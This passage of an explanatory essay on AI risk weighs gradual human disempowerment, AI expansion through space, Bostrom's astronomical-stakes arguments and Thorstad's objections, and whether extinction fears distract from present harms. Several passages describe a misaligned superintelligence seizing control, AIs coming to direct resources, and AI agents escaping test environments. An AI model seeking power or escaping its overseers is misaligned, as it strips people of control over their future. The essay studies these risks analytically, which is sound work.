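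Davidson thinks this group, perhaps a few dozen leaders of the main AI companies and the most powerful countries, would protect itself. Honest AI systems would warn these leaders if they were about to lose control. He guesses that a future where all humans lose power, even though engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

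This narrows the claim considerably but would comfort few people. Ownership may also become a formality. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, yet he has no say in how the government spends them. A future owner who understood nothing of what her companies did might be in much the same position. The comparison has a weakness, though, because English kings lost their power partly through violence, when Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him.

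Davidson also argues that a gradual danger leaves people time to respond, and that they could use AI to help. If that AI were well aligned, handing decisions to it might even be wise, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that more time would help, because companies that profit from replacing people would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments.

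The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might stop them, such as people organising, striking, voting and sometimes fighting. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

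There are signs of such resistance. Raimondo says that opposition to AI and data centres is growing by the day, and Jason Draho, an investment strategist at UBS, expects politics to limit how far workers' share of income can fall. But resistance might not be peaceful. Jedlička predicts that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause a sudden social upheaval, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. If he is right, gradual, quiet disempowerment looks less likely and serious disruption more likely.

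### From lost jobs to other stars

Gradual disempowerment is a second way that AI could come to expand through space. Companies and governments build an industry that can run without humans, and people lose control because nobody needs them any more. In the usual story, a misaligned superintelligence seizes control first and builds that industry itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects gradual disempowerment to leave AIs in charge of the future and of an ever-growing share of its real resources. Kulveit and colleagues imagine almost all economic activity going into vast computing projects that serve goals of no interest to humans.

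Competition could then push the economy into space even if no AI had expansion as its final goal. In Binder's estimates, an automated economy doubles every 18 months if it reinvests everything, and every 36 months if people consume part of its output. After six years, the first economy would be 16 times its original size and the second four times. Companies that gave less to people would grow faster, just as programs that take more resources outbreed those that take less. Once energy or room on Earth ran short, companies that built in space would have the advantage.

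Davidson describes how people might come to accept this. In the most convincing version he could construct, they gradually let AI systems spend resources on their own preferences, telling themselves, "If an AI wants to make paperclips, maybe that's a good use of resources." Belief in AI rights and in machine successors spreads because it justifies what people are already doing for profit. Those who object run fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

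This route requires machines that can run every essential industry and people who tolerate the change for many years, but it doesn't require a sudden takeover or a single AI without rivals. It is also less likely to end in tiling in the strict sense, because thousands of competing companies would probably fill space with many different things, as Moravec imagined, unless one defeated the others. If Davidson is right about ownership, a few humans might still direct the expansion.

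Most disruption from AI does not lead towards AI spreading across the universe. A wrong answer about a voting deadline has no plausible connection with that outcome, and a country that loses millions of office jobs could later create others. The link is closest where AI takes over work that gave people leverage, such as soldiering, policing and running essential industries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a path from displaced labour to lost autonomy. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs, because safer models alone would not be enough.

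| | Tiling the universe | Gradual disempowerment | Societal disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of evidence** | Theorems, physical calculations and tests of a few early steps | Economic reasoning, historical comparisons and trends that have other possible causes | Counts of jobs, flaws, errors and deaths, with AI's contribution often in dispute |
| **Time scale** | Loss of control perhaps within years or decades, expansion over millions to billions of years | Years to decades | Already under way |
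| **Severity** | Possible extinction and the loss of everything humanity could have done in space | Permanent loss of power for most or all people, possibly extinction | From lost income to mass death, but people keep the power to respond |
| **Reversibility** | Practically none once probes have left for other galaxies | Possible early on, very hard once states and companies no longer need people | Often possible for jobs, software and bad information, never for deaths |
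| **Who can act now** | AI developers and the governments that regulate them | Governments, voters, unions and the owners of AI companies | Employers, software makers, election officials, armed forces and courts |

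## How should a remote, vast risk be weighed against a near one?

A government with money for one more project might spend it on retraining office workers or on research into controlling superintelligence. Retraining would help people who have already lost their jobs, while the research might achieve nothing or might help save everyone. One way to compare the projects is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When an outcome could affect billions of galaxies, even a tiny chance of success can give the research the higher expected value.

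### Counting the lives that space could hold

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If the supercluster's roughly 10^13 stars could support an average of 10 billion people each, it could hold 10^23 people at a time. If minds ran on computers built around the stars, it could support about 10^38 lives per century.

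Suppose a project raises the chance of the smaller of these futures by one in a million. Its expected value is

10^−6 × 10^23 = 10^17 lives

This figure is about 12 million times the number of people alive today, and it counts only one generation. A project certain to double the lifespan of everyone now alive would add the equivalent of only 8 billion lives.

The "waste" in Bostrom's title is the potential life lost through delay, which on his lower estimate is more than ten trillion lives for every second that people put off settling the supercluster. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the galaxies remain usable for a billion years, cutting the risk of losing them by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years. According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, most writers now use the phrase for the loss from never expanding,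 or from expanding badly.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that each life counts equally no matter when it is lived or how many others there are. Bostrom thinks it would be enough to assume that a significant part of what matters adds up in this way.

### Does it matter whether the AI expands?

By this argument, an AI that killed everyone and stayed on Earth would do almost as much damage as one that spread across the universe. Either would end 8 billion lives and prevent the 10^23 that might have followed, as would an engineered pandemic that killed everyone. The stakes come from the future humanity would lose, so an AI's spread across vast distances does not by itself make it worse than other causes of extinction.

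The AI's expansion adds to the loss if someone else would have used the space. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that no other civilisation would settle parts of it first. If there were a 10 per cent chance that aliens with lives as good as ours would have filled the supercluster had the AI not expanded, its expansion would add another 10^22 expected lives to the loss. Expansion would also make things worse if it spread suffering.

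By Bostrom's figures, an AI that spared Earth but took everything else would be almost as bad as extinction, because ten billion people are only one ten-trillionth of the 10^23 people our supercluster could hold.

### What if the danger never ends?

Bostrom's calculation treats the vast future as a single prize. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that humanity would have to survive every later century to collect it. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts the expected-value method and supposes that each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

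V = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Halving this century's risk is worth half of *v* in this model, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Removing it is worth *v*, the value of one century, because the next century is as dangerous as before. If the risk is 20 per cent, lowering it by one in a million is worth five millionths of *v*. With 10 billion lives in a century, that comes to 50,000 lives instead of 10^17.

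Expansion through space would make later centuries more valuable. People spreading at a steady speed in all directions would fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
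| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If every century is as dangerous as many people think this one is, the value is modest even with the fastest growth in the table. Pessimism about risk therefore weakens the stakes argument unless the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

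Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Assuming no growth, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the danger soon. Colonies would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars.

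Thorstad leaves open whether AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that it might. Nuclear war could break out in any year that nuclear weapons exist, but people may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. A benign superintelligence could then protect them from other threats. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, which it calls a subjective judgement.

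Even a much smaller chance would restore enormous stakes. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will go on to fill the supercluster for just one century. That century would be worth 10^13 of ours. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would then be worth

10^−6 × 0.02 × 10^13 = 200,000 centuries

In an online discussion, Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, a chance of about this size can make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. He calls his approach "shedding zeroes" because he hopes several objections together will bring the numbers down.

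Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lowers the estimate of future people further by asking how many will actually be born. Birth rates have fallen across most of the world, and one projection he cites puts total future births at no more than 20 to 30 billion. Bostrom's figures describe how many people space could hold, which is a poor guide to how many children people will want. Digital minds might multiply much faster, however, and Thorstad leaves their numbers open.

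### Should tiny chances decide anything?

If the stakes argument depends entirely on a one-in-a-million chance, many people will distrust it. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide what to do. A stranger could exploit a fanatic by promising 10^30 happy lives in exchange for their wallet, since even a tiny chance that the promise is true would seem to justify handing over the wallet.

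Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She may swap it for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but is only 99.9 per cent as likely to work, and she may repeat the swap as often as she likes. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any extra life is about 2 in 10^22.

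To avoid this result, she has to refuse at least one swap that offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk. Otherwise she has to deny that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of these three kinds of implication.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history and can put it aside when it gives bad results. This is a reasonable response to the wallet thief, but it is less helpful for AI, because people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about when the theory gives bad results.

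Price (2024) defends a more modest rule in *Big bang, low bar*: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price thinks people should accept no higher risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. He thinks the objection about tiny probabilities doesn't apply here because many experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

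That is a good answer for governments, whose laws might change the risk noticeably, but a weaker one for a single donor. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a donation might lower it by only one part in a billion.

### Can anyone steer the far future?

All these calculations assume that people can tell which actions lower the risk. Tarsney examines this assumption in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney cites research in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell toward chance as the forecasts approached five years out, and he knows of no collection of forecasts for events more than a century away.

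Preventing extinction is easier to defend than most attempts to shape the future, because extinction is permanent. A newly founded institution may not last, but an extinct species will stay extinct whatever happens in politics. It is still hard to know whether a particular policy makes extinction less likely. Slowing AI down might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let a more reckless developer take the lead.

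Tarsney also compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, about what good health charities can achieve. The other slightly lowers the chance of extinction over the next thousand years, after which humanity spreads at a tenth of light speed. According to Thorstad, the second is better if the continuing risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century, or below about 0.15 per cent if settlers pause for a thousand years at each star.

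Nobody knows the risk that precisely. Once Tarsney allows for this uncertainty, the second option looks much better. But this is largely because of small chances that the future is extremely safe and extremely large, so the problem of fanaticism returns.

### The claims of people now alive

Some people deny that anyone has a duty to bring happy people into existence. In their view, extinction is terrible because of the harm to the people who die. Bostrom estimated that each person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. For today's population, that comes to 320 billion years of life.

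A one-in-a-million cut in the risk would then save 320,000 years of life on average. Thorstad uses $100 as a rough price for a year of life saved by a good health charity, which makes the cut worth about $32 million. A cut of one percentage point would be worth $320 billion. People can therefore justify very large budgets for preventing extinction without counting any future lives, if the money lowers the risk substantially.

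Bostrom adds that future medicine might let some people alive today survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, which would raise the stakes for them enormously. But they would need the medicine before they died of old age, so anyone who cares only about existing people has a reason to want faster technology as well as safer technology.

Other objections do not depend on the size of the future. People may have duties, such as repairing past injustices, that they cannot set aside whenever a larger benefit appears elsewhere. A government also owes something to workers who lose their jobs because of a technology it encouraged. These duties limit what people can decide by expected value, but they don't show that a government may ignore a serious risk that the same workers will be killed.

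### Do fears of catastrophe distract from present harm?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. On this view, attention is limited, and speculation about extinction takes it away from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. It also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

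In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

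Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter. In the first and third experiments, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, one result went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

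This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. People can also rate two dangers highly without giving anything up. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", but lawmakers and funders sometimes have to choose, as when a legislator has time for only one bill.

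For *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. Many of the papers relied on speculative claims about machine consciousness or on precise-looking probabilities. Bareis and colleagues argue that dramatic stories attract politicians and the media, and that attention to one possible future inevitably takes resources away from other problems.

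Bareis and colleagues' examples include a 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction, and a California bill, SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. These cases show that fears of catastrophe have reached lawmakers. But the researchers did not compare the hearings, staff and money devoted to present harms before and after the warnings, or across governments that took the warnings more and less seriously, so they have not shown that these fears pushed other problems aside.

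SB 1047 also fits poorly with the idea that talk of extinction protects companies from regulation, since the bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. The complaint about machine consciousness does not apply to Yudkowsky's version of the fear, because his paperclip maker doesn't need feelings. The criticism about infrastructure is stronger, but it covers only papers listed in two academic databases by September 2024. Binder's later work on automated industry, for instance, deals with these constraints.

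More recent polling suggests that the public can still hold both worries. In the Blue Rose survey of September 2026, clear majorities thought both extensive job losses and a threat to humanity's survival were likely. A single poll cannot show whether one worry weakened the other, but the public had clearly not forgotten present harms.

### Where the two concerns agree, and where they conflict

Price argues that people should deal with short-term and long-term risks together, because rules for AI have to cover both. For example, independent testers with proper access to a model can check whether it gives voters the wrong deadline and whether it tries to break out of a test environment. These tests differ and compete for testers' time, but both require that testers have a right of access and that the company has a duty to respond.

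Incident reporting also serves both concerns. Outside investigators learned much more about how AI agents behave by examining the escapes at OpenAI. A similar public investigation of the school strike in Minab could show whether AI contributed to the children's deaths. Shared reports would help armies and companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes, and would warn people earlier if systems became harder to control. Legal liability also helps with harms that leave someone able to sue, but it cannot compensate anyone after extinction.

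Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. Publishing a model's weights lets small companies and independent researchers use the model without depending on a few powerful firms, but nobody can recall the copies if it proves dangerous. Close monitoring of large computers might reveal a rogue AI, but it might also give an autocrat another way to watch his opponents.

Counting only people now alive can lead to a different conclusion about a long pause in developing stronger AI than counting future generations too. Suppose a ten-year pause delayed new medicines and led to 6 million deaths. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the pause would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. Bostrom's reckoning weighs the ten-year delay against a future of a billion years, so a cut of one in 100 million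 would be enough. A cut of a full percentage point would justify the pause under both ways of counting, but a cut of one in a million would justify it only under Bostrom's.
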